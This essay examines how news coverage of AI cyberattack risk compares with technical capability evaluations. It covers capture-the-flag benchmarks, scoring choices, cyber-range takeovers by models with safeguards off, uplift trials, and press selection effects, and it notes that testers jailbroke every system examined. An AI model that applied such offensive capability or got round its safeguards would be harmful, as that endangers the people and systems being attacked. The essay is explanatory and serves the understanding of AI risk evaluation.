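# Media coverage of AI risks and the technical evidence of what AI models can do

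## What capability tests and news reports each show

The public learns about AI as a tool for attackers from capability evaluations and news reports. Developers, government institutes and academics run the evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do under stated conditions, and publish the scores. Newspapers, broadcasters and trade sites report attacks, warnings and sometimes the scores to a far larger audience. Since 2019, news coverage has sometimes credited models with abilities that the tests did not support and sometimes missed abilities that the tests had already recorded. To tell which has happened, a reader needs to know how a test works and what a report of an attack can establish.

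Most attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The clearest examples come from computer security, because a program can check whether a break-in worked. Attackers look for a vulnerability (a flaw in software) and then need an exploit (a working way to take advantage of it).

### From task to score

A capture-the-flag task is a security exercise in which the solver must break into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 of these tasks from professional competitions. In one, the model must break into a website that asks for a username, a password and a one-time code. The model receives a one-line goal, the site's address and copies of the site's source files. One file contains the username and password (both are "admin"), and another has a bug that lets a visitor bypass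 the one-time code. The copies contain only a dummy flag, so the model has to attack the running site to get the real one.

A language model by itself only produces text, so testers connect it to a program, called a scaffold or harness, that acts on the text. In Cybench, the model receives its instructions and the last three exchanges and writes a command. The harness runs it on a Linux machine and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of turns. A checker then gives the answer 1 if it matches the correct one, called the flag, and 0 if it doesn't.

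Even this simple scoring rule has variants. Zhang and colleagues also split the website task into five questions that lead up to the flag. In one run GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got four right, including the flag, but named the wrong file for the code-check flaw. The run scores 1 if only the flag counts and four-fifths if every question counts equally. Neither score shows whether the model would have found the flag without the questions to guide it.

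The number of attempts matters more. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each try and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds on 10 per cent of single tries therefore has about a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 12. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reports the average over single tries, while OpenAI has reported whether any of 12 tries at a capture-the-flag exercise succeeds. The 10 per cent figure is more relevant if an attacker gets only one try before being noticed, and the 72 per cent figure is more relevant if the attacker can keep trying undetected.

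Test results also depend on the computing budget, which testers usually cap in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates rise by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubles. A model that solves 5 per cent of tasks with 2 million tokens might solve 30 per cent with 50 million, or about five percentage points more per doubling. The models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so a real attacker could easily have afforded to spend more than the testers did. AISI asks evaluators to publish their limits because readers otherwise cannot tell whether a model failed for lack of ability or lack of tokens.

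The harness, the software that supports a model, can change a score just as much. Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, tested 18 models without a harness on breaking into a network. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, against 80 for the leader, but rivalled the leader once the firm gave it a harness. Booz Allen released a product to defend against autonomous attacks alongside the ranking, which is a reason to want the result repeated elsewhere, though it fits what other testers have found about setup.

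How far a result applies outside the test also depends on whether the model's safeguards are on and whether anyone defends the target. Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Testers switch them off when they want to know the most a model could do. AISI did so for its hardest network test, and its own account, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), cautions that the results therefore do not reflect public deployment. Automated protection software was running in that test, but no person or AI system responded to its alarms, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

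### Benchmarks, ranges and trials with people

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score and compare models. Some contain exam-style questions about security, while others, like Cybench, contain practical exercises. In 2024 the best models, working without hints, solved no Cybench task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but by June 2026 Epoch AI judged that the leading model had essentially reached the ceiling. Once that happens, testers can no longer use the scores to distinguish between the strongest models. Epoch AI also notes that most cyber benchmarks measure how well models write exploits. It knew of no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that still left room for higher scores, so a claim that a model is "better at hacking" may rest only on evidence that it writes better exploits.

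Capture-the-flag tasks mostly test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion requires many in sequence. Testers can safely run a multi-step attack on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on one such range, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Testers can count how often a model completes the whole attack or measure the average number of steps it reaches. A model that gets stuck early may have failed because of poor planning rather than weak security skills.

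The same model can score very differently on different tests, so accurate headlines about it can give different impressions. Irregular, a company that evaluates models for their developers, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 20 of 22 single tasks at least once and averaged 59 per cent on complete attack scenarios. On real software and hardware, it scored between 30 and 63 per cent at the three lower levels of difficulty and zero at the highest.

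All of these tests measure the model, while an uplift study measures how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had. Arguments about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what was possible before, depend on the same comparison. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 157 participants attacked prepared systems, half of them randomly given access to AI. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Nearly everybody in both groups failed the harder attacks, so the trial had almost no power to detect a difference on those.

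In a follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions on its own. Using models publicly available in April 2026, the agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real security knowledge. The first study had tested people who asked a 2025 chatbot for advice, whereas in the second a newer model did nearly all the work. A finding of "no significant uplift" therefore applies to a particular model and way of using it, and may be out of date by the time it is published.

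*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two biology studies from that year with different results. In one, 57 novices working at a computer were about four times as accurate with AI. The other, a trial of 153 novices working in a laboratory, found no significant effect. Because of such mismatches, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, since the word implies an improvement before anyone has measured one.

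### Four steps from capability to harm

Between a test score and any damage lie four steps:

1. The model succeeds under test conditions.
2. It succeeds against real targets that people defend.
3. Attackers can get the model, or one as good.
4. They use it and cause damage.

Evidence for one step does not establish the next. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates yearly harm from four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. In its simplest form, the estimate multiplies these factors, so a large rise in one adds little harm if another stays near zero. Test scores bear most directly on the chance of success. Murray and colleagues asked security experts to judge how each factor would change as benchmark scores rose. The experts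 disagreed far more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities, although estimates of probabilities have less room to differ because they must lie between 0 and 1.

The cybersecurity simulation leaves out parts of a real attack. In Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI notes that a real attacker would still have to get into the network, then avoid or outpace the people watching it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the same test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones. A test without defenders overstates the danger to a well-run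 bank but may be a fairly accurate measure of the danger to a neglected company server.

A few exercises fall between steps one and two. AISI ran AI agents in a copy of its own cloud system, with the same detection tools as the live version, and one basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. Some developers also define their risk thresholds in terms of step two. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" cyber level for models that can, among other things, attack hardened real-world systems without human help. It said early on that it could not rule out this level for one forthcoming model. That is a good reason for precautions, but it does not show that the model has broken into such systems.

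Attackers' access to a model depends on how its developer makes it available. If the developer publishes the model's parameters (open weights), anyone can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards, and no one can recall it. Under general release, the public uses the model on the developer's servers, where safeguards apply and staff can close accounts. Vetted access limits the model to approved users or organisations, often security teams who can fix flaws before attackers find them. If a model is for internal use only, an outsider would have to steal it or break into the systems where it runs.

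AISI's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to do a wide range of things its safeguards should prevent, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. Restricting access to a model also works only for a limited time. In AISI figures that The Decoder reported, open models trailed the frontier by about four months on narrow cyber tasks and about seven on cyber ranges, though the second figure is based on fewer scenarios. Tests of a restricted model therefore give a rough forecast of what anyone may be able to run within a year.

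Attackers may also gain little from a capability they can already use. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, give the example of phishing, fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Language models write these messages well, and researchers had warned about this for years. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. A separate industry count fell sharply that spring, which the group behind it attributed to the closure of a free provider of web addresses. Writing the messages was probably never the hard part of phishing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may instead have been slow to adopt the tools, and the 2023 figures don't cover what happened later.

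*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) recommends that developers use a model's capability level as a stand-in for real-world risk, because a proper assessment would have to cover attackers' resources, the cost of adopting the tool and the size of the possible harm. This is reasonable when developers are deciding what form of access to offer, since they have to choose before anyone can observe misuse. But it is an error to report a model's capability level as if it were a measurement of real-world risk.

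### What each kind of report can establish

The term "AI-enabled attack" covers any attack in which people use AI, however much the AI does. At the lowest level, AI helps people with tasks such as drafting a message, translating a document or fixing a faulty script. At the middle level, it automates parts of the work, such as scanning thousands of machines for a known flaw. At the highest level, it runs most of the operation, choosing and carrying out steps while people set the goal and check in occasionally. Deciding where an attack falls on this scale is part of attribution, which means establishing who carried out the attack and with what tools.

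That work is hard because each observer sees only a portion of the event.

| Source | What its makers can see | Step it bears on | What usually stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | The model's actions under known settings | One; sometimes part of two | Whether attackers have the model or would use it |
| Threat report by an AI company | Accounts and requests on its own service | Three and four | Whether the attack worked, and what other tools the attacker had |
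| Incident report by a victim or agency | The way in, and the damage | Four; two if AI ran the attack | Whether the attacker used AI, and which model |
| News story | Whatever its sources disclose | Any of the four | Often, which step the evidence concerns |

Google's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. These attempts are good evidence of what attackers want from a model, but they don't show whether a break-in followed. Official incident counts record attacks but don't show whether the attackers used AI. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, and 337 needed its support. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began by one of four familiar routes,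 including phishing, all of which an intruder can take with or without AI. Aguirre and colleagues want AI companies and threat analysts to build a shared database that matches misuse of models with attacks, since each side holds records that the other lacks.

Statistics on AI harm can also be based on news reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, keeps a public monitor of AI "incidents", in which an AI system led to actual harm, and "hazards", in which it plausibly could have. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news articles into these categories, and the OECD does not independently verify the articles' claims. A rise in the monitor's counts may therefore reflect more harm or more coverage, and threats attract coverage more readily than test results do.

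In a hypothetical case, a government institute tests a model with its safeguards off, and the model takes over a simulated network in nine runs out of ten. The developer offers it only to approved security firms. Six weeks later, criminals lock a freight company's files, and investigators find a script that looks machine-written on one of its servers. A newspaper runs the headline "AI that beat government test hits freight firm". The test is sound evidence of the model's capability, and the locked files are evidence of damage. The script suggests, at most, that someone used an AI model to help write code, which any free chatbot could have done. There is no evidence yet that the criminals had access to the tested model. If the developer's logs later show that someone used an approved account to direct the break-in command by command, the headline will turn out to be right, although its writer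 did not have that evidence at the time.

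## Why threats make news more readily than test results

Newspapers can report only a small share of each day's events, so a capability evaluation competes for space with attacks, arrests, lawsuits and warnings. Research on how the press covers other risks, much of it older than modern AI, gives several reasons to expect newspapers to choose the other stories. The evidence from studies of AI coverage is less clear, partly because the most detailed ones stop before 2025.

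### News values and headlines

Media scholars use the term "news values" for the qualities that make a story more likely to be published. In *What is News?* (2017), Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill updated a well-known list of them after looking at what British newspapers ran and what people shared online. Their list includes bad news, good news, conflict, surprise, drama, magnitude and exclusivity. A story generally needs at least one of these and does better with several. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a review of why negative accounts of people do well, similarly concludes from research on editors' choices that editors put strongly negative, large or unexpected events higher in the running order and on front pages.

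An attack that shuts down a hospital's booking system has victims, a culprit and a date. An ordinary evaluation has none of these, and its result may be that a model solved 31 of 40 tasks where the previous one solved 28, under conditions that take two paragraphs to explain. Some evaluations are newsworthy because they are surprising, as when a model passes a test no earlier model could pass, or dramatic, as when a company holds back a model because of its scores. Editors therefore have good reason to cover the most startling evaluations and little reason to cover the ordinary ones that would put them in context.

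Researchers compile lists of news values from stories that ran and cannot see the ones that editors turned down, which limits the lists as evidence. Experiments with headlines avoid this problem because the researcher can see every version.

The largest dataset comes from Upworthy, a US website that became famous in the 2010s for headlines designed to spread on social media. Its staff wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained records of 22,743 of these experiments, covering about 105,000 headlines and 5.7 million clicks. They analysed the 12,448 that remained after filtering by rules fixed in advance. In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each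 positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent.

These are relative changes. On average, 1.39 per cent of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word brought in roughly three extra clicks per 10,000 views. A site with hundreds of millions of views would notice the difference.

Every comparison was between headlines for the same story, so the result is strong evidence about the effect of wording. It explains why an editor who has already decided to report an AI test might prefer "fails" to "passes" in the headline, but it doesn't show that the editor would choose to report an attack rather than a test. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which don't specifically describe threats. Even at Upworthy, positive words were slightly more common than negative ones, so the writers were not choosing words only to get clicks.

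*Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) reports that people post links to negative articles more often, which gives journalists a further incentive to write them. People who get their news through other people's posts therefore see only the stories that journalists chose to write and other readers chose to share.

### What people die of and what they read about

To say that the press over-reports something, one needs to know how often it happens, and deaths are counted by cause. In 1979 Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared newspaper articles about different causes of death with the number of people who died of each. As quoted in *Charting Death*, they found that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicides, but homicides got about three times as many articles, which also tended to be more than twice as long.

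Combs and Slovic also studied readers. According to *Medicine in the Popular Press*, people's estimates of how often each cause kills correlated closely with the amount of press coverage but not with the actual death rates. The correlation doesn't show whether newspapers shaped the estimates or reporters and readers were both drawn to the same vivid deaths.

Newer studies of far more articles have found the same kind of gap. Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* describes work by Calvin Isch of the University of Pennsylvania, who searched 823,406 articles published by major US outlets between 1999 and 2020. Heart disease got one article for every 323 deaths, while terrorism got 36 articles for every death, more than 11,000 times as much coverage. Isch also found that articles about sensational risks mostly discussed collective policy as the remedy,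 whereas articles about chronic disease usually advised individuals to change their habits. If AI coverage follows that pattern, stories about attacks will include calls for government action more often than stories about slower harms do.

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) made a similar comparison for the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. The Catalan newspaper Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025) gives some of the figures. Heart disease accounted for 29 per cent of deaths and 4.1 per cent of the *New York Times*'s coverage of causes of death, while terrorism accounted for less than 0.001 per cent of deaths and 18 per cent of the coverage. At Fox News, homicide made up 52 per cent of such coverage. Our World in Data added terrorism to the list because the media often cover it, which favoured a large gap.

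Drama doesn't fully explain which threats make the news. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention*, a US study from 2020, ranked underlying causes such as tobacco and firearms by deaths and by media mentions, and found essentially no correlation between the two rankings (−0.02). The most mentioned cause was poor diet, which isn't a dramatic subject. Tobacco was mentioned least, although it caused nearly 16 per cent of deaths.

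The comparison with AI is imperfect. Heart disease kills about as many people this year as last, so there is seldom anything new to report, whereas the abilities of AI models change within months. Past deaths are also a poor guide to a growing risk, so coverage out of proportion to past harm isn't necessarily wrong. If editors had covered AI-enabled attacks strictly in proportion to the damage done so far, they would have ignored evaluations that gave early warning of the next ones. But the preference for sudden events over slow ones does apply to AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that databases of AI incidents built from news reports over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse harms.

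### How one story becomes many

The research so far concerns single stories. Two older theories deal with what happens once a story is out.

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Roger Kasperson and colleagues tried to explain why some risks that experts rate as minor cause great public concern, while some serious ones cause little. They compared information about a risk to a signal passing through relay stations, such as scientists, reporters, officials, campaigners and friends. Each station picks out part of the signal, strengthens or weakens it, and passes it on. The public response depends partly on how much information there is, how much people dispute it, how far they dramatise it and what it symbolises to them. That response can then have effects well beyond the original damage, such as lost sales or new regulation.

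A test report on an AI model might travel along such a chain. The testers write that the model, with its safeguards off, took over a simulated network that nobody was defending. A trade site mentions that the safeguards were off but not that the network was undefended. A national newspaper leaves out both conditions, and an official who has read only the newspaper says that the threat is grave. Although nobody has lied, the official is reacting to a result that the testers never reported. Coverage can also understate a result, if a reporter dismisses a real advance as just another company boast. Because the framework fits both outcomes, it is more useful for describing an episode afterwards than for predicting one.

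Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein proposed a more specific process in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). It starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. When people voice a fear, others hear it more often, recall it more easily and so find it more plausible, and some of them voice it in turn. The cascade continues because some people lack information and take others' apparent beliefs as evidence, while others have doubts but keep quiet for fear of looking callous or foolish. Kuran and Sunstein call people who set off cascades on purpose, whatever their motives, "availability entrepreneurs".

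Under this theory, the number of people repeating the belief is weak evidence that it is true, though it may still be true. If ten outlets report an AI-run attack and all rely on one company's blog post, the reader has evidence from only one source. The belief that AI threats are marketing can spread the same way, with each sceptical column citing the last.

Threats also made news readily in computer security, long before language models. Sean Lawson, a communication scholar, uses the term "cyber-doom" for scenarios in which hackers black out cities or wreck an economy, with effects like those of a war or natural disaster. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2013), he compared these scenarios with the history of blackouts, disasters and the bombing of cities, and concluded that societies hold up much better than the scenarios assume. Such scenarios are useful to reporters because they offer drama and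 magnitude before anything has happened. Lawson's argument still has force because it concerns how people and institutions cope. It doesn't address how capable attackers' tools may become, so reporters cannot use it to dismiss a test result.

### Where reporters get their information

Journalists have difficulty checking claims about an AI model because the developer often controls access to it, runs many of the tests and decides what to publish. Developers have also become less open about their models. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) summarises Stanford University's yearly AI Index, in which the average openness score for developers of large models fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Most developers of notable models do not release their training code.

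*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) has the best figures on how this dependence affects coverage. The researchers took 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022, and had trained coders record whether each one stressed benefits or costs. They also noted whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion, either as company staff or as university researchers building it.

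| Who the article cites | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The gap is wide, but the type of story must explain some of it. Reporters covering a product launch naturally cite the people who made the product, and those investigating a biased algorithm cite its critics. Reporters also did not always adopt their sources' views. Vicsek and colleagues found that 21 per cent of single-sided articles still stressed drawbacks, and that in these articles the journalists had supplied the criticism themselves. This was much more common at the *New York Times* than at the *Wall Street Journal*.

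In 2021, a developer had an interest in making its product look good. A developer that warns about its own model's hacking skills is also claiming that the model is powerful, so journalists' dependence on companies could produce alarming stories as well as flattering ones. The articles Vicsek and colleagues studied are too early to show whether it has. The remedy in both cases is a source who has tested the model and has no stake in the answer.

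Reporters also find things that testers aren't looking for. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) cites reporting on the Dutch child benefits scandal and on COMPAS, a program used in US courts to predict reoffending. Both cases concerned harm from systems already in use, and a laboratory test of the software could easily have missed it.

### How selection distorts a true record

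Accurate news stories can still give a false impression if the press reports alarming results more often than others. As a hypothetical example, suppose that testers publish 100 evaluations in a year, 5 of them alarming. The press reports 80 per cent of the alarming ones (4) and 5 per cent of the other 95 (4.75 on average). Of the 8.75 evaluations reported, 4 are alarming, or about 46 per cent. A reader who assumes that the news is a fair sample will think alarming results are about nine times as common as they are.

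If a share *p* of results is alarming and the press reports alarming results at rate *a* and other results at rate *b*, the alarming share of the news is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). For a given *p*, this share depends only on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 16 to 1 here. If the press reported both kinds at the same rate, the alarming share of the news would equal the alarming share of results, 5 per cent.

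A change in the mix of coverage is harder to interpret than the mix in a single year. Suppose the share of reported results that are alarming rises from 46 to 64 per cent the following year. Models may have become more dangerous, so that 10 evaluations in 100 are now alarming. But the same rise would occur if editors lost interest in routine results and reported 2.4 per cent of them instead of 5, with nothing else changed. A reader couldn't tell from the news alone which had happened.

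The same invented press missed one of the five alarming evaluations. Newspapers that strongly favor alarming results can still miss a serious one, particularly if it is technical or comes out on a busy news day. Their coverage can overstate how common such results are and also omit the most important one.

### What studies of AI coverage found

Studies of large samples don't show that threats dominate AI news as a whole. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) covers 91,930 English-language articles about AI, of which 19.1 per cent mentioned a negative effect. Vicsek and colleagues found more articles that stressed benefits (46 per cent) than drawbacks (37 per cent). About one in ten mentioned AI's part in crime, war or security problems, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The most common complaint, in over half the articles,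 was that AI didn't work well enough.

Language about disappointed expectations was also more common than hype in that sample. But Vicsek and colleagues defined hype as extravagant optimism, so its rarity doesn't by itself show that the papers were careful about danger. The articles they studied also date from just before ChatGPT's release, when AI coverage was in a lull. Of the later studies they cite, some found more emphasis on risk after the release, while another found that positive coverage still prevailed.

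Two studies by the same team cover January 2022 to October 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. The first, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), collected 42,853 articles from 27 countries and used GPT-4o to identify those that described negative effects of AI. It found 16,312, or 38 per cent. Of these, 50.6 per cent covered what the team called societal risks, chiefly job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk appeared in 7.2 per cent.

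These shares cover only six of the team's twelve risk categories, because GPT-4o could not reliably recognise the other six. The dropped categories include system and operational risks, where one would look for failed tests and malfunctions.

The six-country study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, fills part of that gap. Allaham and colleagues used a different set of seven categories, and this time GPT-4o's sorting agreed well with their own. Among 12,385 articles that described negative effects, the share on malicious use ranged from 31 per cent in the United States to 39 per cent in Australia. The share on the safety, failures and limits of AI systems was at most 21 per cent in any country. Malicious use was the most common category in every country except the United States and South Africa, where social, economic and environmental harm came first.

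The categories are too broad to settle whether threats get more coverage than tests, although the result appears to suggest that they do. "Malicious use" included disinformation and manipulation as well as cyberattacks. In right-leaning US outlets, it also included complaints that the government was making AI "woke". "Safety, failures and limits" covered both chatbots that make mistakes and models that might have dangerous capabilities. A story about an evaluation could fall into either category. The two studies also drew on the same news archive for the same months and mostly missed articles behind paywalls, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would be.

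### Rising counts and a steady share

Rising counts of AI incidents seem less alarming when compared with the total amount of AI news. Help Net Security reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news articles, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reached 435 incidents a month at the start of 2026. The OECD team told an AI conference in January 2026 that incidents had stayed stable relative to all the AI events it detected. By early December, the monitor's front page carried a notice that incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news.

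The number of reports on AI risk can rise while their share of AI coverage falls. If risk reports rise from 100 to 300 while all AI stories rise from 1,000 to 4,000, the share drops from 10 to 7.5 per cent. The count matters more for how worried people become, while the share matters more for judging whether editors are growing more selective.

An overall share can also hide changes in individual themes. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, including cyberattacks, child safety, privacy and health. Some themes grew as a share of the coverage, some came and went, and some declined.

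Neither the count nor the share measures how dangerous AI is to use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that counts can rise because AI is more widely used, as well as because of more coverage or more harm per use. It proposes estimating harm and exposure separately, as epidemiologists do, before drawing any conclusion about risk. Other researchers are trying to learn more from the reports themselves. According to TIME, Simon Mylius of MIT FutureTech and colleagues have built a tool that uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's reports by type and severity of harm, though nobody has fully validated it yet.

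Automated sorting can record a test as an attack. One entry in the OECD monitor, dated 1 December 2026, combines AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6 models on a simulated network with reports of real disruption to Canadian government services. The monitor's language model classified the pair as an "incident" rather than a "hazard", describing the break-in to the simulated network as actual harm in its written reasons. A second entry from the same date covers a breach of Canadian government networks, so the Canadian events may be counted twice. Other entries from that day record only warnings, including a former OpenAI researcher's prediction that advanced AI could reduce the value of the world's assets by up to $500 trillion. The monitor labelled that one a "hazard", but its headline total of about 19,500 includes both hazards and incidents.

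### Do extinction stories crowd out present harms?

Some critics of AI coverage argue that stories about human extinction draw attention away from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and fraud, and that this suits AI companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Depending on their group, participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about extinction-level threats, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI.

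People who had read about extinction rated AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but they did not consistently become less worried about present harms. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines did rate the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. That difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

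This is good evidence about how a handful of headlines affects readers straight afterwards. But the critics also worry about space in the paper and politicians' time, and Hoes and Gilardi measured neither. The 27-country figures are somewhat reassuring about space for the years up to 2024, because a subject that appears in 7 per cent of articles about AI's negative effects can't have pushed out much else. The figures don't include 2026, when warnings of extinction got far more coverage.

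### The missing comparison

None of these studies directly compares coverage of attacks with coverage of evaluations. It is plausible that attacks get more, given what researchers know about news values and causes of death. The studies also don't estimate the two rates in the invented example, the shares of alarming and routine evaluations that the press reports.

It would not be especially difficult to measure whether attacks get more coverage than equally serious test results. A researcher could list a year's confirmed attacks and every evaluation that the main institutes and developers published that year, have experts rate how serious each was without seeing the coverage, and then count the stories about each. It would be harder to decide which event some stories were about. The press may ignore an evaluation in March, then report it widely in June because somebody has just used a similar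 model in an attack.

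## 2019 to 2024: withheld models, uplift trials and open weights

### GPT-2 and the "too dangerous" headlines

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research group, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening text for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. About half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects that came up often in those pages, such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

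OpenAI listed malicious uses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam or phishing. It reported no test of whether GPT-2 made any of these easier. It released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, calling the decision an experiment and saying it was not sure the decision was right.

The next day, the Independent ran Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*. OpenAI's announcement didn't contain the phrase "too dangerous". The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* blames both OpenAI and journalists for the headlines. OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, and its email combined news of one model with a discussion of whether anyone should release text generators at all. Its staff later explained that they hadn't been sure whether GPT-2 was dangerous,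 and that they worried more about text generators in general. Much of the reporting under the headlines was careful. "Too dangerous to release" fairly describes how OpenAI acted, but it implied that the company had found the model to be dangerous, when it was only unsure that the model was safe.

OpenAI then released larger versions in May and August 2019, while outside researchers studied them. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes a survey in which 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen which GPT-2 articles to show, as a propagandist would. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a version over five times as large.

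The full model came out that November. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but acknowledged that it couldn't see every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI knew of nobody who had actually used it that way. Readers gave the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the August version's 6.72, so withholding the full model no longer achieved much. The Independent ran Griffin's (2019) story under the headline *AI deemed 'too dangerous to release' makes it out into the world*.

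The lack of known misuse in those nine months doesn't show whether the caution was excessive. GPT-2 may have been too weak to help anyone malicious, or the misuse may have gone unnoticed. The dispute continued in 2025, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. By then, OpenAI had described its handling of GPT-2 as outsized caution that came from expecting AI to advance in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that the caution had not been based on that expectation and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time. He feared that the company now wanted overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would delay a model.

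Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, is more critical of the decision to withhold GPT-2. He wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* (2024) that every misuse OpenAI had listed did happen, but mostly years later, with much better models and less effect than he had expected. The most disruptive use, producing poor-quality web pages for money, wasn't on the list. He also suspects that withholding GPT-2 provoked other groups into copying it to prove OpenAI wrong. Training such a model cost perhaps $50,000 in 2019 and, by his rough estimate, $250 five years later, so nobody could have controlled it for long.

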